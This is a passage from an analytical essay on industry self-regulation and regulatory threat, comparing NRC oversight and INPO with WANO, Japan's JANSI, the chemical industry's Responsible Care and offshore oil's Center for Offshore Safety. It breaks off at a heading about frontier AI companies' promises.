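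At least two resident inspectors will remain at each plant, so the NRC will keep its daily presence. But these inspectors will take over some of the work of regional specialists, and seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025. The commissioners also want to train regional inspectors for licensing work, as the agency moves resources from oversight to new reactors. Crowell pointed out that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident blamed the NRC for being too preoccupied with licensing.

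On September 18, 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that write the NRC's budget, asked Nieh what would make the agency restore a requirement it had dropped. In their letter, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they also requested baseline data and a list of any inspections that the NRC had deferred or narrowed to make time to rewrite its rules, and gave him 15 days to reply. The question about restoring requirements matters because the commissioners said in their March memorandum only that the staff could readjust inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance", without defining such a decline.

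### Nieh's argument for relying on INPO

Nieh thinks INPO and the companies running the plants have earned lighter oversight. He spent decades at the NRC, worked for the utility Southern Nuclear, and spent time at INPO. Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, advised against looking for new ways to measure safety culture, partly because industry organizations already monitored it more closely than the NRC did. At the agency's annual conference in March 2026, he told INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, that INPO's and the operators' performance made him confident in the changes. The next month he called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", quoted in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

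The NRC used similar reasoning in 1982, when it cut its management appraisals because INPO was doing the same work. King gave this reasoning some support at the conference, recalling that INPO had at times noticed a plant's decline before the NRC did. INPO's intrusiveness lets its evaluators see a lot, but it doesn't explain why utilities act on their findings. If utilities act partly because the NRC might find the same fault, INPO's record depends partly on the NRC, and Nieh cannot use that record as evidence that the NRC is needed less.

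Nieh also said that when he joined Southern Nuclear, it was about to spend nearly $1 million on work during a plant outage because NRC inspectors had asked some questions, although there was no violation. He presented this as a waste of money that could have improved the plant's equipment, and he may be right. But the story weakens his case, because it shows how seriously the utility took its regulator. Fewer visits by inspectors will reduce this kind of pressure.

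Willard endorsed the NRC's new direction. According to the transcript in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), he also said that INPO believes in "a strong, independent regulator" because "it benefits us". He did not explain how, but he may have meant that utilities listen to INPO more readily when the NRC is strong, or only that the public trusts nuclear power more. He said INPO now follows each plant's performance continuously instead of relying on a visit every couple of years, and shares more with the NRC than it did 13 years ago. This monitoring and sharing could make up for some of the lost inspections, but it would also make the NRC more dependent on INPO for its knowledge of the plants.

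Two commissioners were more cautious. Crowell wrote that INPO's work complements NRC inspections and should not replace them. In *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) argued that the cuts make the NRC rely more on utilities to find their own faults, and that the agency should therefore reconsider its agreement with INPO. The commission told the staff to review the agreement, but only after an assessment due in December 2028.

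### Reactor companies outside INPO

The established utilities all belong to INPO, but companies developing new reactors still have to decide whether to take part. Their choices may show what attracts a company to INPO when it has not already been a member for decades.

In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's separate program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy thought they might, and the other four gave no answer. The pilot program was meant to have new designs running by July 4. The Energy Department authorizes these test reactors itself, so they can run without an NRC license.

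An adviser to Aalo said it was "too early for us to fully commit" to INPO's framework without a better understanding of how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, which are very small reactors. He said Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. His explanation is direct evidence that a company's view of INPO can depend on what the NRC does, but it does not show that Aalo would join out of fear. The company may want to avoid building its procedures around INPO and then having to redo them to fit federal rules.

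The NRC had not settled those rules by the spring. Morgan Lewis noted that oversight of advanced reactors was still under development and might not include resident inspectors. New reactor companies also have one less reason to join INPO until it can accredit training for such reactors.

The supplier program had 11 members in April, including Westinghouse, TerraPower, NuScale and X-energy. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies and was in early talks with five more. No later count appears to be public, so it is unclear whether Oklo has joined. Reactors of five designs started self-sustaining nuclear reactions between June and early November, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). On November 9 the NRC issued a construction permit for a plant that will use X-energy's design, according to Patel's *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in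 Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (2026).

Many of the suppliers in INPO's program hope to sell reactors to utilities that already belong to INPO. That would be reason enough to join, so their participation doesn't show that companies join as they get closer to the NRC. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers question anything that does not directly add to their profits and have not yet seen what INPO does for reliability. Some of their hesitation is reasonable, because INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors.

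The established utilities would still suffer if a newcomer had an accident. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, described this as a risk to the entire industry. That risk gives the utilities a strong reason to want startups in INPO, but they have little power to bring them in. Insurers may have more power, since they use INPO's practices in deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

### Can INPO stand alone?

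INPO may no longer need much help from the NRC. Its members have had more than 45 years to build simulators, train staff and get used to criticism from their peers. They also have a large commercial interest in reliability. Place estimated that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. Their insurer and other chief executives still put pressure on them, and the NRC keeps all its power over the operating license.

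On the other view, utilities behave well because the NRC is watching, so their good record is a poor reason for it to watch less. The invented example of a utility considering dropping out of self-regulation shows how a moderate cut could matter. In that example, the NRC had a 10 percent chance of discovering a lapse, which led to a 2 percent chance of a long shutdown, and the utility stayed in. If the chance of discovery fell by 38 percent, in line with inspection hours, the chance of a shutdown would fall to 1.24 percent. The utility's expected loss from NRC action would fall from $12 million to about $7.4 million, and it would gain about $1.8 million by dropping out.

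Detection will probably not fall that far, because the NRC is keeping its resident inspectors and tried to cut the inspections that found the least. But in the example, a fall of about a quarter would be enough. Most real utilities are presumably far from the break-even point. The danger is at the few close to it, and industry-wide averages could hide it.

### Why it is too early to tell

Most of the cuts are too recent to have had a visible effect. Morgan Lewis expected the NRC to introduce the new inspection program only in its next annual cycle. The trouble at Davis-Besse and Millstone built up for four years or more before it reached a crisis, so a good safety record in 2027 would be little evidence that the cuts were harmless.

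Serious events are also rare. Suppose the industry has 10 accident precursors a year. Chance would typically move the count by about three in either direction, so a 30 percent rise would look like an ordinary bad year. Even over four years, a 30 percent rise, from 40 events to 52, would be only about twice the normal variation.

The NRC cut inspections at every plant at about the same time, rather than starting with half of them, so there is no comparison group. Meanwhile, it is rewriting its safety rules, and demand for electricity from data centers is giving utilities more reason to keep reactors running. The added demand could lead utilities to value INPO's advice on reliability more, or make them reluctant to shut reactors down for repairs.

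Researchers can still compare scrams and accident precursors with those of earlier years, because neither measure depends on the new threshold for findings. They should look at the worst plants as well as the average. They could also compare faults that utilities found themselves with faults discovered only when equipment failed. The NRC has made these comparisons harder by dropping its separate procedure for checking the performance indicators that utilities report, although inspectors will do some of that checking under other procedures.

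INPO has the best data and could publish how long utilities take to correct its findings, without naming any plant. Emergency preparedness lost more than half of its NRC inspection hours, while reactor safety lost about 30 percent under King's plan. If the threat of NRC action matters, utilities should become slower to correct INPO's findings on emergency preparedness than its findings on operations. The comparison would be imperfect, because the NRC cut inspections most where it thought plants were already doing well. INPO could also report whether utilities still lend it as many experienced people as before, since a member can quietly withdraw support without resigning.

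The most useful evidence from the startups will be when each one joins INPO. If several join soon after the NRC announces strict oversight of microreactors, that would support the idea that INPO depends on federal pressure, whereas joining after an insurer or customer insists would suggest a commercial explanation. Crowell asked the staff to identify, by the end of 2026, indicators that would show the cuts had weakened oversight, but the commission left his deadline out of its decision.

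## Comparison between countries: why WANO has less leverage than INPO

The NRC regulates every plant that INPO evaluates, so it is hard to tell from American plants alone what INPO could do without the NRC. Nuclear operators in other countries review one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which borrowed many of INPO's programs but has members under more than 30 national regulators. If INPO's authority depends on the NRC, WANO should have less authority than INPO, especially where the regulator is weak.

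### How WANO works

WANO began in 1989, three years after the accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. On May 15, representatives of nearly all the world's nuclear operators met in Moscow to sign its charter. Lord Marshall, who headed the body that ran power stations in England and Wales, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

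According to WANO's *Our history*, WANO now has more than 125 members, which operate over 460 reactors. WANO has an oversight office in London, a support center in Shanghai, and regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Each regional center has its own governing board (WANO's *Governance and structure*), which probably makes it harder to hold every plant to the same standard.

In a peer review, a team from outside the company compares a plant with WANO's standards of excellence and writes a report on the plant's strengths and areas for improvement. WANO does not publish these reports and has no legal power over a member that ignores one. Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*, reported that members would face sanctions for non-compliance after that year's reforms, but there appears to be no public case of WANO imposing them. Expelling a member would not stop its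 reactors, and other operators would know less about them.

| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The NRC, for every member's plants | A different one in each country |
| Insurance | The utilities' own insurer ties premiums to INPO's grades | No single insurer covers all members |
| Chief executives | Hear every plant's grade once a year | General meeting every two years; WANO decided to add grades only in October 2011 |
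| Training | The NRC accepts INPO accreditation as a way to meet a federal rule | No comparable role in law |
| Time between reviews | About two years | Six years until 2011, then four, with a follow-up after two |

WANO's record before Fukushima fits the prediction that a peer-review body without a licensing agency behind it will recruit members more easily than it improves the worst of them. Every commercial operator had joined, and WANO had reviewed every plant at least once. But WANO's managing director acknowledged in his slides, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), that 21 plants had missed the six-year goal for reviews, some going 10 to 13 years between them. About 30 reactors, or 7 percent of the world total, submitted no event reports for others to learn from. Reviewers kept finding the same faults on return visits. The world's plants had improved over 20 years, but the gap between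 the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed.

That gap is weaker evidence than the missed reviews, because any operator can host a review, but a poor operator with old reactors could lag for years even while taking WANO's advice seriously.

### What WANO told Tokyo Electric

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami 14 to 15 meters high hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters. The water knocked out most of the plant's electricity, and fuel melted in three reactors.

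Before the accident, WANO had reviewed Daiichi twice, TEPCO's two other nuclear plants a total of three times, and its head office once. In a 2013 report, TEPCO said the findings mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control. The company took some action on each finding, but its employees felt that follow-up inspections interfered with their normal work. They seemed to care more about avoiding findings than learning from them. Some review or audit was always under way, and TEPCO later doubted that its nuclear division had taken the results seriously.

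These reviews could hardly have warned TEPCO about the tsunami, because WANO did not yet examine plant design or preparations for severe accidents. But WANO had separately warned operators about flooding. In 1999 a flood at the Blayais plant in France disabled important emergency cooling systems at two of its four reactors, and WANO issued two reports on it, one with specific recommendations for all operators.

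Daiichi's staff decided that neither report applied to them, according to INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), a review TEPCO requested. Wind and river conditions had caused the French flood, while Daiichi stood on the ocean and its staff had already analyzed high winds. TEPCO's managers told the reviewers that they took no action on such reports if the direct cause did not exist at their own plants. INPO's team thought a broader reading might have led TEPCO to consider the French remedies, which included watertight doors.

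WANO could not make TEPCO defend that decision. The NRC can require a utility to answer a safety question under oath, so an American utility might have found the French reports harder to dismiss. But Davis-Besse's owner also failed to learn from leaks at other plants, even though both INPO and the NRC oversaw it. INPO's team said that many plants around the world had been no better prepared than Daiichi for a severe accident.

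### Japan's regulator before the accident

Japan's regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament found that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", as Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reported. In 2008 TEPCO ran preliminary simulations suggesting that it had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk. It did not follow them up, and reported them to NISA only on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) also blamed NISA for failing to review the simulations.

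NISA still had some power over utilities. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had covered up problems found in its own inspections, and soon afterward that it had cheated on a government test for leaks in the containment of Daiichi's first reactor. NISA ordered that reactor to stop for a year. TEPCO then shut down its other reactors in stages to repeat the leak tests, and by April 15, 2003, none was running. The company's president and five other executives resigned. This was harsher than almost anything the NRC has done to an American utility.

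The government's response to the scandal did not make TEPCO safer against floods. Inspectors visited each plant four times a year and concentrated on quality-management paperwork. TEPCO said it wrote thick manuals, collected evidence that it had followed them, and came to think that satisfying the inspectors was enough. The company had an interest in blaming its regulator, but its account fits the objection that threatening to punish violations does not produce excellence.

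Fear of a shutdown also discouraged improvements. Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) quotes TEPCO's admission of a "latent fear" that it would have to close the plant until it had put severe-accident measures in place. Fear can also lead people to hide problems. In February 2012, a reactor at South Korea's Kori plant lost all AC power for 12 minutes during refueling, and the plant's manager concealed this from the regulator and the company's headquarters, according to Felgate's *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2012).

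NISA had the legal power to close reactors and had used it, but it lacked the knowledge or the will to press TEPCO about tsunamis. To a utility that wanted to avoid trouble, keeping quiet about a danger looked safer than fixing it.

### What WANO changed after Fukushima

Felgate asked in his slides whether WANO had failed. WANO's members unanimously approved a set of reforms in October 2011. WANO would review plants every four years instead of every six, add grades, and review every member's head office within six years. It would also cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of design. The Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centers had to hire more staff to do this, according to NS Energy. NS Energy did not mention the Atlanta center, perhaps because INPO was already evaluating American plants often.

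No government could have imposed these changes on operators in more than 30 countries, so they are good evidence for the rival explanation that operators act because an accident anywhere hurts them all. The response to WANO's first request after the tsunami is even better evidence. On March 17, 2011, WANO asked every operator to check whether its plants could cope with floods, earthquakes and a loss of power. By August it had replies from every commercial reactor in the world except those at Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini. The replies were candid, reporting 218 instances in which equipment needed in an earthquake was not rated to survive one.

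They may have expected their own regulators to ask the same questions soon. This kind of fear fades, as the industry-wide threat of regulation does. WANO was founded in response to an accident, yet two decades later some of its members were going more than ten years between reviews.

### Japan's version of INPO

Japan already had domestic peer review before the Fukushima accident. The industry set up a peer review network after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999, and in 2005 merged it into the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, which reviewed Daiichi twice. In November 2012 the industry created the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), a stronger body modeled on INPO.

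JANSI gives each plant one of five ratings and shows the ratings to the utilities' chief executives at a meeting only for them. *Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI)* (Webster, 2022), a presentation by JANSI's chairman, describes the incentive as "honor and shame". JANSI has more formal authority in one respect than INPO, whose strongest formal sanction is suspending a member. According to JANSI (2022), it may recommend that a utility shut down a plant, and it has free access to the utilities' information. It also planned to tie its ratings to the utilities' property insurance premiums, as INPO's grades are in the United States, instead of to their JANSI dues.

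Copying INPO took a long time. All the utilities' chief executives joined JANSI's board only in June 2018. By July 2022 JANSI had carried out 25 peer reviews, or fewer than three a year, and WANO did not yet accept them as equivalent to its own. Webster thought senior executives understood and supported JANSI but people at the plants understood it less well.

Japan also replaced its regulator. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority introduced stricter standards in July 2013, when most of the country's reactors were idle and their owners needed its approval to restart them. By April 2015 it had held more than 200 meetings to check plants against those standards, according to JAIF's *JANSI Annual Conference Features Views of Power Utility Presidents* (2015). Utilities waiting for approval have strong reasons to welcome JANSI's advice. But the Fukushima accident, the new regulator and the new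 peer reviewer all came within about two years, so we cannot tell from Japan's experience which mattered most.

Before 2011, Japan had peer review from both WANO and a national body, and its utilities had strong commercial reasons to avoid an accident. These were not enough to make TEPCO question its assumptions about tsunamis. It is less certain whether a tougher regulator would have been enough.

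### France and the Blayais flood

According to the Carnegie Endowment, European countries significantly strengthened their plants against floods and other extreme events after the flood at Blayais. Japanese operators knew about the flood but did much less. We would expect this difference if operators take WANO's warnings more seriously where a strong regulator might ask about them.

France is a poor test of this because the flood happened there, so the French regulator and the plant's owner, Électricité de France (EDF), would have had to respond even if WANO had never written a report. Other European countries are a better test because they had to learn from another country's accident. But it is unclear whether their operators acted on WANO's advice, their regulators' demands or what they heard from their French neighbors.

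France also lacks the peer pressure between chief executives that INPO relies on. EDF runs all of the country's nuclear power plants, so its chief executive has no French counterparts to face at an annual meeting. A strong regulator may therefore have to supply more of the pressure, as France's did in the 1990s over cracked reactor lids, which it treated as more urgent than the NRC did. WANO's reviews of French plants are confidential, so nobody outside the industry can check whether EDF fixes the problems they identify faster than TEPCO did.

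### Does the Atlanta region perform best?

Robert Willard, INPO's chief executive and vice chairman of WANO's Atlanta center, said in March 2026 that the Atlanta region was the best performing of WANO's four, "largely because of" the American industry. He was praising his own organizations and gave no figures, and WANO does not appear to publish scores by region. In the same discussion, which the NRC transcribed, he called the NRC the "gold standard" among the world's regulators.

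The high output of American plants makes the claim plausible, but output is a poor way to compare regions. In August 2012, 48 Japanese reactors were shut down, which lowered the Tokyo region's output without making those reactors more dangerous. French plants often reduce power when demand is low. WANO's count of sudden automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation would be a fairer measure, because it leaves out the time a reactor spends idle.

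Even a fair ranking would be weak evidence of what the Atlanta center achieves. Suppose that American plants make up three-quarters of its region and average 90 points on a 100-point scale, while the other plants average 80. The region would average 87.5 and rank above a region averaging 82, even though its plants outside the United States scored lower on average than the plants in that second region.

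### How much the regulator can explain

Regulation is only one of the differences between the regions. Many American plants belong to private companies that lose money when a reactor stops, while the Russian and French operators belong to the state. Some operators cannot afford repairs they want to make. Reactor designs, ages and insurance also differ. With four regions and at least five plausible causes, several explanations would fit any ranking equally well.

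The regulator can account for only part of INPO's lead over WANO, and nobody has the data to say how large a part. WANO's members could have voted for more frequent reviews and for grades even before 2011, without any help from a regulator. Their votes could not have created a single regulator or a training rule that recognizes accreditation, and a common insurer would have been hard to arrange. The regulator probably matters most with companies like TEPCO that treat outside advice as a nuisance, and less for the average performance Willard described.

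WANO could test this with records it already holds. Plants outside the United States that belong to its Atlanta center have the same reviewers as American plants, but the NRC does not regulate them. If they leave as many findings uncorrected as similar plants in other regions do, while American plants leave fewer, something about the American setting matters more than the quality of the reviews. Comparing reactors that one company runs in different countries would help identify what it is, because those reactors have the same owner but different regulators.

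## Comparison between industries: self-regulation with and without a regulatory threat

Chemical manufacturers, oil drillers and transport companies have also tried to regulate themselves, under much more varied government pressure than nuclear utilities face. Researchers have studied the chemical industry's self-regulation using data on thousands of plants.

### Two threats from Brussels

Héritier and Eckert compared the European plastics and paper industries, which adopted voluntary programs while European legislation was a real possibility. Makers of PVC plastic promised to recycle more of it and phase out some additives, and paper companies promised to recycle more paper. The threat of legislation got companies to organize, but that threat weakened once they had averted legislation. Both industries faced the threat and adopted programs, so the comparison cannot show whether they would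 have organized without it.

The threat behind the American utilities' pledge on training lasted longer, because the NRC kept checking the results.

Meyer describes a threat that backfired. European freight companies used many incompatible containers in the 1990s because the standard international container wastes space when loaded with European pallets. Companies that combined road and rail transport began meeting in a technical committee of CEN, a European standards body. In May 1997 they provisionally agreed on a long and a short container. One would have held up to 33 pallets, against 25 in the comparable international container, and both could be stacked on ships and barges.

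In 2003 the European Commission proposed making these designs official European standards. Companies could still use other containers, but the Commission hinted at further legislation if they did not adopt a common standard. It would not explain what it had in mind, and rumors spread that it would eventually ban other containers or deny their owners subsidies. Companies believed the threat because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing laws on them. The private standard-setting process began to fail almost immediately.

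Meyer argues that the threat exposed a technical process to political conflict. A shipping company that disliked the new containers could ignore a voluntary standard, but it had good reason to fight one that might become compulsory. Operators of ships and barges would have preferred narrower containers. The evidence comes from one case, supported by 18 interviews. The Commission also offered official recognition while making the threat, and recognition alone might have drawn in the opponents.

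The container case gives some support to Eugene Wilkinson's warning that a federal training rule would halt work on accreditation. But utilities had less reason to fight one another, because a training rule would not have left some of them with the wrong equipment, as a common container design does.

### A program without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Chemical companies therefore had the same motive for self-regulation that William Lee called "interdependence" among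 nuclear utilities.

The association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company that had promised to reduce its waste could keep that promise by redesigning a production process or just by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a company but had never done so. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

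King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1987 to 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

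Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that the program did not make members clean up faster. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

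Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry began regulating itself through Responsible Care. If the program protected companies from the effects of one another's accidents without making their plants cleaner, it also gave them less reason to press careless competitors to improve.

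King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which in Joseph Rees's phrase had the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also write that INPO has twice shown the NRC an INPO assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. That was presumably Peach Bottom, where INPO's part in the order is disputed. The contrast suggests that a regulatory threat may strengthen self-regulation, but INPO also has far fewer members, they compete less with one another, and it sends its own evaluators to their plants. Any of these differences could explain why INPO seems to work better.

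### Who joins

Companies that join a voluntary program differ from those that do not. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care attracted larger and better-known companies, and companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. A heavy polluter has more to learn from other members and more to gain from the program's reputation. Comparing members with non-members therefore mixes the program's effect with differences that existed before anyone joined.

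Accident records show that such a comparison can be misleading. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents from 1988 to 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Each year there were 1.59 accidents per 100 plants owned by members of Responsible Care and 1.12 per 100 plants owned by other companies. Taken alone, these rates would suggest that the program makes plants more dangerous.

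To isolate Responsible Care's effect on accidents, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that made companies more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal law classed as hazardous air pollutants. Companies had to install equipment to reduce these pollutants whether or not they joined, so those with a high share could keep the program's pollution pledge at little extra cost, and they joined more often. If they also had fewer accidents than their size, industry and past inspections would predict, membership was a likely cause. The method fails if plants that emit more of these pollutants are safer or more dangerous for some other reason.

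*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. This implies that without the program, members' plants would have had accidents almost four times as often as non-members' plants did, which is a lot to attribute to differences between the companies. The result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the program gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30 percent. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

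### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by the same two researchers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, applies a similar method to pollution at 2,735 plants. It uses conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join Responsible Care. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but Dow gains no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then becomes cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, the program may be the cause.

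Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no such improvement on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7 to 9 percent more toxic air pollution per employee than they would have outside the program, a difference about as large as the industry's normal reduction in a year. A small group of plants did reduce pollution because of the program, as Dawson and Segerson's model would suggest, but pollution rose in a much larger group.

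The same companies had joined the same program, so the program's lack of formal sanctions cannot explain why it did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to the rules and incentives around the program. A company that prevents accidents reduces its legal liability and insurance costs. Several of the pollutants in the data were unregulated, so reducing them often earned a company nothing.

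This supports the idea that voluntary programs work best when government rules back them, but the two goals also differ in cost. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, while managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention, and workers want to avoid getting hurt. INPO's work is closer to accident prevention in these respects. Responsible Care also used some of INPO's methods. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed their counterparts at companies that had fallen behind.

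King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would make the program more effective. The association made it mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents before and after the change at 1,136 facilities, some owned by members and some not. Certification had no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Outside audits may also change little if a bad report has no consequences for the company.

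### Surveillance and explicit threats

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined whether American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves from 1993 to 2003. The EPA offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat from the regulator.

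Explicit threats and regular inspections may both work through fear of punishment, but they affect a company at different times. A manager who promises to police a plant because of a regulator's threat may escape that threat as soon as the regulator accepts the promise. Regular inspections continue afterward, so an inspector can discover that the company did nothing. Inspecting competitors as well reassures a company that it will not be the only one paying for compliance. An explicit threat may also make managers resentful, as Ayres and Braithwaite feared, so that they do only what the regulator can check.

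Another possible explanation is that the threatened facilities were already less likely to keep their promises, because regulators tend to threaten companies they distrust. Researchers can account for past violations, but not for everything an inspector has noticed about a plant's managers.

Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement. Their earlier paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less. The improvement was clear only at facilities with clean compliance records.

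These findings fit nuclear power better than an explanation based on threats alone. The NRC rarely threatens to close a plant, but its resident inspectors are there every day. In 2026 the agency kept its legal powers but reduced its inspections. If surveillance makes companies keep their promises, the inspections were the more important of the two to keep. Ho Nieh could reply that most American plants have good records, and that good performers were the ones that policed themselves well in these studies. But Toffel and Short's results give little reason to expect the same from a plant with a poor record.

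### Where the studies agree and clash

Case studies like Héritier and Eckert's follow companies as they create a program, while the statistical studies mostly measure what companies do after joining one. This difference explains some of their apparent disagreements. A threat of legislation can lead an industry to write a voluntary code, as it did in Europe, but companies may still not keep their promises, as at the facilities Short and Toffel studied.

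Meyer's case conflicts more directly with Héritier and Eckert's, because a credible threat disrupted a voluntary process instead of starting one. Timing may explain the difference, since the plastics and paper companies organized to avoid a law, while the freight companies had already reached a provisional agreement when the Commission intervened.

The evidence from Responsible Care is also mixed. The pollution studies support King and Lenox's view that companies will take advantage of a program without sanctions. The accident study suggests that a program can work without sanctions of its own if the law and the insurance market already punish the same failures. INPO's formal sanctions are weak too, so the accident study may be the more useful comparison for nuclear power.

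These studies could compare Responsible Care's members with nonmembers because most chemical companies stayed out of the program. INPO can't be studied this way because every company that operates an American nuclear plant is a member.

Selection also distorts comparisons between industries. Governments usually threaten an industry because they expect trouble there. If threatened industries then perform worse than others, the threat can look useless even if it prevented something worse. The comparison can also make a threat look more effective than it was, because officials may prefer to threaten industries with a strong trade association that could organize a response. Those industries might have regulated themselves successfully without the threat.

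### An INPO for offshore oil

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill. President Barack Obama appointed a commission to investigate, and in January 2011 it recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute like INPO. *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* (Oil & Gas Journal) and *Government, industry unprepared for risks* (Safety+Health), both published at the time, name INPO as the model, although Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe the recommendation as modeled on Responsible Care.

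The commissioners proposed self-regulation alongside a new enforcement agency in the Interior Department, calling self-policing "an important supplement to government oversight". They wanted both because "regulatory oversight alone will not be sufficient to ensure adequate safety", as quoted in Snow's *Spill panel*. Inspectors can check equipment and paperwork more easily than they can change how people treat a warning. In a survey of crews working for the rig's owner, Transocean, weeks before the explosion, about 46 percent felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

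*Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the final report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, presents drilling in federal waters as a privilege that the industry has to earn through better safety. Control over access gives the government power over oil companies somewhat like the NRC's power over utilities, because a company that loses access to federal waters loses the oil beneath them.

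The commissioners doubted that the American Petroleum Institute (API) could set reliable safety standards, because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. It had spent years opposing rules, like those in some other countries, that would have required companies to run formal safety management systems. But in March 2011 the API itself created the new body, the Center for Offshore Safety in Houston.

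| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Link to lobbying | Utilities lobby through a separate association | Part of the API |
| Membership | Every company licensed to operate a commercial nuclear plant | Voluntary; many offshore companies stay out |
| Who checks a company | INPO's staff and peers from other plants | Auditing firms that the company hires |
| What they check | The plant's performance, against a standard of excellence | The company's safety management system |
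| Pressure from peers | Chief executives hear every plant's grade | No comparable grading |
| Insurance | The utilities' own insurer ties premiums to INPO's grades | No comparable link |

The center is tied to federal law much as INPO is through its role in training. In October 2010, before the center existed, the Interior Department issued a rule requiring offshore operators to have safety management systems. Since 2015, accredited outside auditors have had to lead the audits of those systems, and the government lets the center accredit the auditing firms. A company therefore needs a privately accredited auditor to comply with the federal rule. But the center accredits the auditors, whereas INPO's accrediting board judges the utilities' own training programs.

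The center collects reports of accidents and near misses from its members and publishes the totals. These can help companies learn from one another, but they are poor evidence of whether the center makes drilling safer. The members report on themselves, companies that chose to join may have been safer already, and the government tightened its own rules and reorganized its offshore regulators in the same years. No independent study appears to have separated the center's effect from these factors.

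The closest evidence comes from the chemical industry, where Li and her colleagues could not detect any benefit from adding outside auditors. Offshore oil companies, like INPO's founders in 1979, faced an angry public and a government writing new rules after a recent disaster. This pressure led to a new organization, but it did not get oil companies to let their competitors inspect and grade them.

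## What frontier AI companies have promised, and how well they have kept it

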